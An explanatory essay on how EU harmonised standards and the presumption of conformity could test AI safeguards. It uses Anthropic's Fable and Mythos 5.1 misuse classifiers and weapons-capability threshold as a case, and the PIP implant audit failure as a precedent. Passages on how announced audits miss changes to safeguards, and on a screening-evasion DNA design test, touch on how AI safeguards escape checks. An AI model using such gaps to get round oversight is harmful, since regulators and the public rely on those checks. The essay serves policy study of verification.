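# Technical standards and presumption of conformity as tests of whether AI safeguards are adequate

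## How a standard can stand in for a judgement about safety

A technical standard is a published document in which experts set out how to make, test or manage something. Regulators use standards to decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, and the European Union has written product law around them since 1985. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this approach to AI, including the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers test those models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. When a developer finds such an ability, at present it mostly decides for itself whether the protections around the model are good enough, so an outsider who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word needs a test that the developer did not write.

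### One model and its safeguards

The American company Anthropic faced this decision in September 2026, with a model that it offers in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions, for vetted users. (The successors, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents, keep the arrangement.)

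A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models describes one called CB-1. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the threshold, so as a precaution it treats this one as if it does.

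A safeguard is a measure that reduces the risk from a model. Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers that screen use in real time, controls on who is exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Safeguards are adequate if together they bring the risk down to an acceptable level once a model has passed the threshold. Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

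That may well be right. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards, ran most of the evaluations in-house and judged the results, with outside testers supplying some of the evidence. It also changes the level of protection when it sees a reason to. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they were catching too much harmless work, while it continued to bar dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. There is a decent case for the change, since a filter that turns away ordinary biologists hinders legitimate research. Still, Anthropic decided how much blocking was enough both before and after the change.

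### What an outside yardstick would need

A standard can replace a judgement about safety only if it sets a required level of protection and specifies a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it. Someone other than the developer then has to check the result.

*Standard Setting*, an explainer on the AI Act's standards (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), uses the example of lead in food. Experts decide that a type of food is acceptable if a laboratory finds less than a set number of parts per million of lead in a representative sample. People who know nothing about lead poisoning can then apply the rule. A similar standard for Fable 5.1 might require its classifiers to stop 99 of every 100 attempts to extract help with a weapon, using attempts that specialists write and keep secret from the developer. The 99 is made up, and choosing it over 95 would mean deciding how much risk the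 public should bear for how much benefit, which laboratory tests can't settle. Pouget and colleagues raise the same issue about the AI Act's wording on acceptable risk when they ask to whom the risk should be acceptable.

A good test is also hard to design. Anthropic had experts rate, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped them plan an attack. Two of the chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Automated tests avoid this disagreement but can measure the wrong thing. In one, the model has to design DNA fragments that would evade gene synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic intends to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. These tests measure the model's ability, but tests of its safeguards would have the same two problems, since judges would disagree and automated scores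 could be repeatable without meaning much.

Anthropic measures a model's ability with numbers. It counts a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. But it gives its conclusion on whether the biology safeguards are adequate as a phrase rather than a number, and explains its reasons in a separate risk report.

Many standards don't require a particular level of safety. A performance standard, such as the lead limit, sets a result to be reached and a way to test for it. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, published in 2023, covers how an organisation runs its processes (who is responsible, what staff write down, how often managers review it). A developer could follow such a standard fully and still choose a weak classifier. Orderly procedures probably help a company catch more of its own mistakes, but an auditor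 who certifies them has not judged whether the safeguards are adequate, so that judgement is still left to the developer.

Pouget and colleagues expect the AI Act's first standards to favour process requirements. They argue that the field is too diverse for numerical limits and lacks the decades of experience with stable products that food experts can draw on, so applying the standards properly will still take expert judgement. They were writing about narrower AI systems, but the lack of stable products looks at least as bad for frontier models. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks.

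### The European method since 1985

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and have left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described this policy in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025. An essential requirement is a result that a product must achieve, described in general terms. For example, the AI Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk AI system after the provider's precautions be "judged to be acceptable". High-risk systems include AI safety components of regulated products and AI systems for a list of sensitive uses.

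Turning such words into something an engineer can follow takes six steps in the account that Pouget and colleagues give.

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, naming the parts of the law to cover and a delivery date.
2. Experts draft the standard, by consensus. For AI they do so in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two private standards bodies.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft.
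4. The same national bodies vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish it.
6. The Commission assesses the published standard against the law and against its own request.

If the assessment goes well, the Commission cites the harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Citation gives the standard its legal effect. Authorities and courts then presume that anyone who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity, and it does not apply before citation.

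The Commission has limited control over the content of the standards. Its officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and it holds that it may not interfere with a standard's technical substance so long as the standard fits the law. Its main power is to reject a standard. It plans to judge the AI standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and compliance must be objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources.

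If read strictly, the last criterion is a problem for any management-system standard. Yet the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, so the Commission needed a standard for that too. It found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because that standard uses a different concept of risk and its management system serves a different purpose, so CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, EN 18286.

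Legislatures leave judgements about safety to technical standards partly because members of parliament lack the expertise to, for example, test a classifier. A committee of engineers can also revise a standard when the state of the art changes, without reopening the law. Firms want to know in advance what will satisfy the authorities, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists this legal certainty as a main benefit. A common standard also puts competitors under the same conditions. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation states that timely standards and guidance reduce the risk that member states interpret and apply the rules differently.

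These reasons are good when the open questions are technical, but weaker for questions like the choice between 99 and 95. A drafting committee is no better placed than anyone else to answer such questions, and it will answer them if the law does not.

### Three ways to show compliance

The EU AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk, and *Article 55* gives their providers four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave, and they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Finally, they must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

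None of the four obligations in Article 55 specifies a required level. For example, the article does not specify whether security must be adequate against an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels that grade a developer's security by how capable an attacker it could probably stop. Article 55 does not refer to any such scale, but it sets out three ways a provider can show that it has done enough.

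Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a provider can gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, on condition that the Commission has cited the standard. The presumption covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. This is the strongest position a provider can be in, but it is not yet available for general-purpose models. The Commission's requests to CEN and CENELEC, made in 2023 and 2025, both concern high-risk systems. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds the words "as applicable", which seem to give the Commission considerable discretion over when to request standards and what they should cover.

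Until such a standard appears, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has been available since July 2025. Anthropic takes this route, and its system card refers to an internal compliance framework that it wrote partly with the Code in mind. A code carries less weight than a cited standard. In the Digital Omnibus, the legislators describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and state that they give no presumption of conformity. For that reason, they removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act and publishes its findings. A provider that follows the Code has an accepted way to make its case, but the Commission can still find that case inadequate without first having to overturn a presumption.

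A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Without an external benchmark, the judgement on adequacy passes from the developer to a regulator, which has to make it from scratch, and the developer does not know beforehand what will count as adequate. Commission guidelines give only limited help. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains that they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act but are not binding, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

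Standards are somewhat less voluntary for frontier models than descriptions of the system usually imply. The provider of a model with systemic risk may ignore a harmonised standard and work from the legal text, as the maker of an ordinary product may, but Article 55 then expressly requires the provider to prove to the Commission that its alternative is adequate.

### What the presumption covers and who has to prove what

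Both articles grant the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duties in question. If the Commission cited a standard on protecting model weights, a provider that followed it would get the presumption only for the cybersecurity duty. The Commission could still ask whether the provider's misuse classifiers do enough to mitigate systemic risk, and the provider would need another way to show that they do. According to the Commission's FAQ, each cited AI standard will include an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, to show what the standard covers.

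Gaps can also open during drafting. Pouget and colleagues describe how a working group that cannot settle a dispute may leave the controversial material out, so that the published standard covers less than the Commission asked for. Experts from competing firms and countries would probably disagree about the required level of protection, so a standard on safeguards might well have thorough clauses on documentation and none on how good a classifier has to be. The Commission would have to notice this when it assesses the standard, and either refuse to cite it or limit what it counts for.

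Within its limits, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity", in the Commission's words. If CEN and CENELEC had adopted the invented rule of 99 attempts in 100, the Commission had cited it and Fable 5.1 had passed, officials at the AI Office might still suspect that some new trick gets past the classifiers. They would then have to show that Anthropic falls short of the Act, whereas without the standard Anthropic would have to show that it complies.

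The difference matters more for AI than for toys or toasters, which an inspector can buy in a shop and take apart. Anthropic runs most of the tests on its own models and knows its classifiers far better than any official does, so a presumption would put the burden on the side with less information. The Commission would also be disputing the result of a standard it had reviewed and cited. The European Parliament or a member state can also object formally to a cited standard, and the Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal ends the presumption for every firm that relied on the standard.

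### When the Commission may write the rules itself

The Act has a fallback for when standards are missing or inadequate. Under *Article 41*, the European Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have happened: the standards organisations declined the request, they missed the deadline, their standards did not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or their standards did not comply with the request. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect one to be published within a reasonable period.

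For frontier models, the first condition is the main constraint. The Commission cannot use Article 41 to write its own substitute for a standard on the Article 55 duties unless it has first requested that standard, however urgent the need.

Common specifications also put more pressure on firms than harmonised standards do, because a provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the legal requirements to at least an equivalent level. They are designed to be temporary. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the parts of the common specifications that overlap with it.

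The Commission has been reluctant to adopt common specifications. When the standards for high-risk systems fell behind schedule, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage, might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. In July 2026 the legislators instead used the Digital Omnibus to postpone the main high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They gave the late standards as one of their reasons.

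## Breast implants and connected devices: how the European method has worked for other products

The European method was almost forty years old when the AI Act adopted it, so other products show how it works in practice. Its best-known failure involved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which held valid certificates for years while it filled implants with unapproved silicone. In a more ordinary case, the Commission found faults in the cybersecurity standards for connected devices before any firm could rely on them.

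### How PIP got its certificates

Under a 1993 EU directive, the maker of a high-risk medical device needed an assessment from a notified body before it could sell the device. A notified body is a private firm that a member state has authorised to assess conformity with EU law. The maker chose and paid this firm. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, which did much of the work through a French company in the same group.

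The procedure relied mainly on PIP's quality system, meaning its written rules for designing, making and inspecting implants. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had to audit the system, check periodically that PIP was applying it, and examine a file on the implant's design. Under the directive, a notified body "must presume" that a quality system meets the requirements if it follows the relevant harmonised standards. The presumption of conformity therefore applied to the quality system, and the procedure did not require anyone to cut open an implant and test the gel.

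The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, gives the dates of PIP's approvals. TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design file. It submitted the file on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate less than three weeks later, on 15 March. The file named a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil, but by then PIP had been using something else for more than a year.

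### What the auditors looked at

French criminal investigators established that PIP began using the unapproved gel in October 2002. Its purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from that year, and in 2004 it bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the certified implants. Staff deleted the unapproved gel from the purchasing database but left the NuSil entries unchanged, so anyone who added them up could have seen the shortfall. They hid the unapproved gel itself only when they knew auditors were coming.

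The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), records that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. In the French proceedings, TÜV Rheinland counted thirteen audits. The judgment also says that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

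The French courts reached a somewhat different view. Auditors had told the criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and the courts found that the auditors had gone through PIP's purchase orders. The two versions may be compatible, since auditors can look at some orders without examining a firm's accounts. But the French version is worse for TÜV Rheinland, because it means the auditors had the evidence in front of them.

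The auditors could miss the fraud because they checked only samples of PIP's work. According to TÜV Rheinland's lawyers, they reviewed documents, questioned employees or followed randomly chosen batches to see whether PIP ordered, received, tested and stored its materials as its quality system prescribed. A genuine order for NuSil gel passes such a check even when the implants do not match the documents. To notice the fraud, someone had to compare all the gel that PIP bought with all the implants that it made, or test an implant. TÜV Rheinland regarded neither as part of a routine audit.

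The auditors did find other problems. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) reviews a judgment by the Paris appeal court, which had found that the audit reports recorded serious and recurring deviations in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints and incidents. The Paris judges concluded that auditors from the French company had played these down and had recommended that PIP keep its certificate. They also found that this company had grown steadily closer to PIP and had set the notified body's fee.

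French health inspectors found the unapproved gel when they visited PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010, and the company was in liquidation by the end of the month. The French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Estimates of the number of women involved are rough. A lawyer for the victims, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, put it at 400,000 worldwide, and The Republic reports "hundreds of thousands". TÜV Rheinland's lawyers pointed out that only some of the implants contained the unapproved gel.

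### Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that if it had checked delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough unless there were grounds for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required.

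In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices and inspect the maker's business records, but gave them no general duty to do so. Once there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The judges reasoned that its duty to suspend or withdraw a bad certificate would otherwise be "a dead letter". Disagreeing with the German appeal court, they also held that the notified body's work serves to protect patients. Whether a patient can claim damages from the notified body depends on national law.

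The weakness of this rule is that an auditor has to look harder only once there is evidence, and one who sees only what the maker has prepared may never find any. Much therefore depends on what counts as evidence, a question the French courts spent years on.

### What the French courts decided

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015. In 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris.

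Meanwhile a second group of claims reached Aix, and this time the court found against the certifier. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that the court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 for each. It turned away 6,205 others whose documents did not show that they had the certified model. Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV Rheinland liable, with provisional sums of up to €6,000, but only for the period from September 2006. The judges thought that by then the warning signs called for an unannounced visit. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer, quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin, said that the Paris decision contradicted a ruling by the Versailles appeal court that January.

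The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023. It accepted that the gap between the approved gel PIP bought and the implants it made was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit, and that such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since staff hid the gel only before announced audits. Asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the suspicion. But the court quashed parts of both judgments over when the certifier's responsibility began. The Aix judges had chosen April 2001, before the fraud started, while the Paris judges had chosen 2006 despite finding that PIP had bought no approved gel in 2004. The court sent both questions to the appeal court in Lyon.

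Payments have been slow and vary widely. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards of between €7,000 and just over €37,000 to 13 women. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports that a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants in January 2024, and that TÜV Rheinland's lawyer recommended an appeal. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, cites further Cour de cassation rulings that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections. French law on this point now looks fairly settled, though settling it took more than a decade.

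### Was it simply fraud?

TÜV Rheinland has always replied that PIP deceived it. AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018) reports that the company called the fraud "undetectable" after the 2018 ruling. It also told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a notified body could not have discovered the fraud while carrying out its legal tasks. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* adds that a criminal court counted the company among the victims. In 2016, a French appeal court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud, and sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

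This reply has some merit. An auditor has no police powers, and the comparison that would have revealed the fraud was laborious. The certifier's lawyers explained that it would have meant picking out the orders for one gel among many materials, including seven other silicone gels from NuSil, and then allowing for stocks and cancelled orders. They also cited official figures that put the rupture rate of PIP's implants at around 0.04% from 2002 to 2007, about average for silicone implants, with an increase only at the end of 2009. If those figures are right, injuries to patients would not have exposed the fraud for about seven years.

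The argument is much weaker for 2004, because old stock probably could not have filled 20,000 implants two years after purchases had collapsed. A certificate must also provide some assurance when the maker is dishonest, because that is when patients most need an independent check.

In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation on medical devices, which required notified bodies to do several things that had been optional. They must now audit the maker at least once a year. At least once every five years, they must also visit unannounced and test a sample of devices or of material from the production line. For devices in the highest risk class, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished devices. The check on quantities would very probably have caught PIP in 2004. The law firm Jones Day (2019)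 advised notified bodies that the French requirements apply in addition to those in the regulation.

The legal minimum of one surprise visit every five years still leaves a long gap. PIP's fraud lasted about seven and a half years, so this minimum would have guaranteed only one surprise visit during the fraud, possibly several years after it began.

### Connected devices and the missing password

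EU law on radio equipment covers almost anything with a wireless connection, from phones to baby monitors. In 2022 the Commission published rules that add three cybersecurity requirements for many of these devices. The devices must not harm networks, must protect personal data and privacy, and must have features that guard against fraud. The same year, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards.

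The requirements were due to apply from August 2024. In 2023, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission delayed them by a year, to 1 August 2025, the date given in guidance from BSI, the British standards body. The EU later did the same with the AI Act's high-risk rules. A maker that follows cited standards in full can declare conformity with these requirements itself, but one that doesn't must go to a notified body. If the Commission had kept the original date, every maker of a covered device would have needed a notified body at once. Drafting was hard partly because the standards had to cover many kinds of equipment, according to Think WIoT's *New Cybersecurity Rules for Radio Equipment*.

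The three parts of the finished standard, EN 18031, cover internet-connected equipment in general, equipment that processes personal data (including toys, childcare products and wearables), and equipment that handles virtual money. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three on 28 January 2025, six months before the new deadline, but with restrictions.

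The best known of these concerns passwords. All three parts of the standard allow a maker to let users go without a password. The Commission considered that a device that permits this would not deal properly with the risk of unauthorised access and so would not meet the legal requirements. It also found that some of the access controls permitted in the part on toys and childcare equipment might not be compatible with control by a parent or guardian. The part on money accepts several methods of securing software updates, such as digital signatures or access controls, but the Commission judged that none of them is sufficient alone where financial assets are involved.

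A restriction is a notice printed beside the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It does not change the standard's text or ban anything. Suppose two makers of baby monitors both follow EN 18031 fully. The first requires parents to set a password, and *Guia aplicacion EN 18031*, a guide on a Spanish government website, explains that the password restriction does not affect such a product. The second lets parents skip the password. It loses the presumption of conformity for the whole legal requirement in question, not only for the password clause, and has to show a notified body by other means that its monitor is secure enough.

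The restriction on updates, by contrast, applies whatever the maker does, so following the standard's criteria for secure updates never gives even a firm with excellent updates a presumption of conformity. The Commission also withheld the presumption from the sections called "rationale" and "guidance", which contain explanations and examples rather than specifications.

Public review of a privately written standard worked fairly well here. Experts had drafted a standard that permitted devices with no password, and the national standards bodies had approved it. Officials then removed the legal advantage of using that option without rejecting the whole standard, which would have left makers with nothing to follow a few months before the deadline.

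But the Commission could only take things away, so the gap in the criteria for updates remained. The review also came at the end, which was a bad time to send a standard back because the text was final and the deadline had already moved once. The Commission examined a document, and didn't need to test any devices to see what was wrong with an optional password.

### Safeguards that outsiders can't easily test

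A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is more like PIP's gel than a password, because users can't inspect it and an auditor sees what the developer chooses to show. The auditor could confirm that a developer has sound procedures for building and updating its classifiers while a weaker version runs on customers' traffic. This could happen without fraud. Anthropic openly loosened its biology blocks in August 2026, but a certificate from July would still have described safeguards that no longer existed.

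Announced audits of AI developers would be even less useful than those at PIP, because a developer can change a software setting in minutes, whereas PIP's staff had to move drums of gel. Inspectors would do better to test the model through ordinary customer accounts, without warning, and to keep doing so after certification. They may also be able to use a cloud provider's records as they could have used NuSil's delivery figures. If a classifier is supposed to screen every request, the number of requests it processed should match the number the model answered.

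Security against theft of the weights is harder to check, because inspectors cannot test it through a customer account. They would need the developer's permission to attempt a break-in, and a few years without a known theft would prove little, just as normal rupture rates proved little about PIP's implants. Liability is also less useful here. French courts could order a certifier to compensate women years later, but compensation is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, and no certification firm could cover the damage.

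The method that the Commission used on EN 18031 would catch some faults in a standard for AI safeguards. If the standard let a developer turn off its classifier for any customer who asked, an official could spot that by reading it. The invented rule of 99 attempts in 100 would be harder to review, because the official would need specialists and access to the model to find out whether the test attempts resemble what a skilled attacker would try. If the Commission restricted the clause, a provider of a general-purpose model could not turn to a notified body, because the AI Act does not give notified bodies that role for such models. The Commission would have to judge the safeguards itself.

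## The first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act

No provider could gain a presumption of conformity under the AI Act until more than two years after it came into force. On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited the Act's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists as (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors examined the same type of system at PIP.

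### From request to citation

The European Commission started the work with *M/593* (2023), a request to CEN and CENELEC dated 22 May 2023, more than a year before legislators adopted the Act. The request set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In April 2025 *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two bodies expected to finish in 2026.

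The Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025, to match the final text of the Act, and set a new deadline of 31 August. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) attributes the extension to the complexity and novelty of the subject. But the new deadline left only ten weeks for work that CEN and CENELEC had publicly expected to take until 2026. Officials had been preparing the new request since 2024, so the deadline may already have been outdated when the Commission adopted it.

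The public enquiry on the draft standard *prEN 18286* (2025) began on 30 October 2025, according to its CEN catalogue entry. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and the Commission cited it four months later.

The whole process took nearly 41 months. Drafting took 29 months before the public enquiry began, and the enquiry and approval took a little over seven.

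When the Commission made its first request, Anthropic was on the first generation of its Claude models. By the time of the citation, it had moved through Claude 2, 3 and 4 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and a developer that replaced every model that quickly would release about seventeen in 41 months.

This comparison is a little unfair to EN 18286, because a rule about who approves a test plan still applies when new models are released. It would better suit a standard that listed the attacks a misuse classifier has to withstand. Drafters who began such a list in 2023 would have had chatbots in mind, but by 2026 developers were selling agents that work for hours on their own.

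### Why drafting took so long

For the first year, the experts in JTC 21 worked from the proposed Act because legislators were still negotiating it. They then had to adjust their drafts to the final text. The Commission had also asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to human oversight, and wanted them to use the same terms and fit together, so a delay in one draft could hold up others. For example, EN 18286 refers to another standard, prEN 18228, for risk management, and prEN 18228 was still a working draft when the public enquiry on EN 18286 began.

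*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that disputes over which standards to write, and what each should cover, tested the limits of the committees' decision-making. The newsletter adamleonsmith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable. It also reports that the revision of the European cement standard has taken longer than the AI work and has been under way for more than a decade.

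The drafters also had little existing practice to write down. The Commission asked for standards that reflect the state of the art, which it defined as what the field accepts as good practice, not necessarily including experimental research. In several areas the Act covers, there was no accepted practice.

In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These are basic matters to leave unsettled so late. But unlike the review of EN 18031, this one took place while the drafters could still change the text.

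### Why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled that out because the standard's purpose and concept of risk differ from those of Article 17, the Act's rule on quality management systems.

The JRC brief explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly marks down older applicants. The company that sells it risks a lawsuit or bad publicity, and might reasonably rate that risk as low if applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, even though they still lose the job.

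*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, by three auditors at BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), describes further gaps. ISO/IEC 42001 is used to assess whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is used to assess whether each AI system on a defined list complies with the Act. A company can also choose which of the ISO standard's controls to use, and that standard has no counterpart to the Act's rules on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

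Still, JTC 21 reused a good deal of ISO/IEC 42001. The draft of EN 18286 marks several clauses as modified versions of that standard's clauses, and Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management responsibility, planning, staff and internal review. Most of the new text is in the parts about individual AI systems.

The Commission was probably right to reject ISO/IEC 42001. Accepting it would have given providers a standard much sooner, but authorities would have had to presume that companies were complying when they had mainly assessed the risks to themselves.

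### The emergency measures of October 2025

Both deadlines had passed by October 2025. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional package of measures to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". CEN and CENELEC could also skip the final vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well, and deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

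Both changes have drawbacks. People who receive a nearly finished text have less influence than people who help to write it. If a consumer group found a serious fault during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the standard with the fault in it. Once the Commission had cited that version, providers could rely on it until a revision replaced it, unless the Commission noticed the fault and restricted the citation.

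CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary. They had consulted the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and stressed that every draft would still go to a public enquiry open to all. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about the drafting group but a weaker one to concerns about the vote, because drafters have more reason to act on comments if they still need the national bodies' approval.

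EN 18286 seems to have gone through the normal procedure. Its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The text also changed after the enquiry. For example, a sentence added to the scope since the October draft states that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk systems. The small drafting group probably had little to do with EN 18286, since the draft was ready for the enquiry two weeks after the boards met.

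### The law waits for the standards

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the member states agreed on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the duties would have applied. By then, EN 18286 had no citation, and the other main standards were still drafts.

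The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blames the postponement on the late standards and on delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

The postponement is defensible because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards the Act had led them to expect. But it means that a slow standards committee can, in practice, delay a law that an elected parliament has passed. Companies that would rather not have the duties then have little reason to speed up the drafting.

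Naderi and colleagues' slides, dated 21 July 2026, show five other main standards still in draft:

| Draft | Subject | Articles of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

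Work was also under way on supporting standards for subjects such as bias and the testing of language and vision systems. If CEN and CENELEC finish the main drafts by the end of 2026 and the Commission takes four months over each, as it did with EN 18286, providers would have the standards about seven months before the duties begin. That schedule leaves little room for delay, and the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

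The Omnibus requires the Commission to request additional standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. It also means some providers will have less need for prEN 18282, because a high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### What EN 18286 requires

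If a company sells a tool for ranking job applicants, the public enquiry draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) requires its managers to adopt a quality policy, name the people responsible and make sure that staff are competent. They also need a written strategy for meeting each of the Act's essential requirements. The company can use cited standards, common specifications or its own methods, but it must justify its own methods with objective evidence.

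The engineers then turn the legal requirements into specific features of the tool, test it before sale, and write technical documentation and instructions for employers. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and look into complaints. It must also report serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died and fifteen days otherwise.

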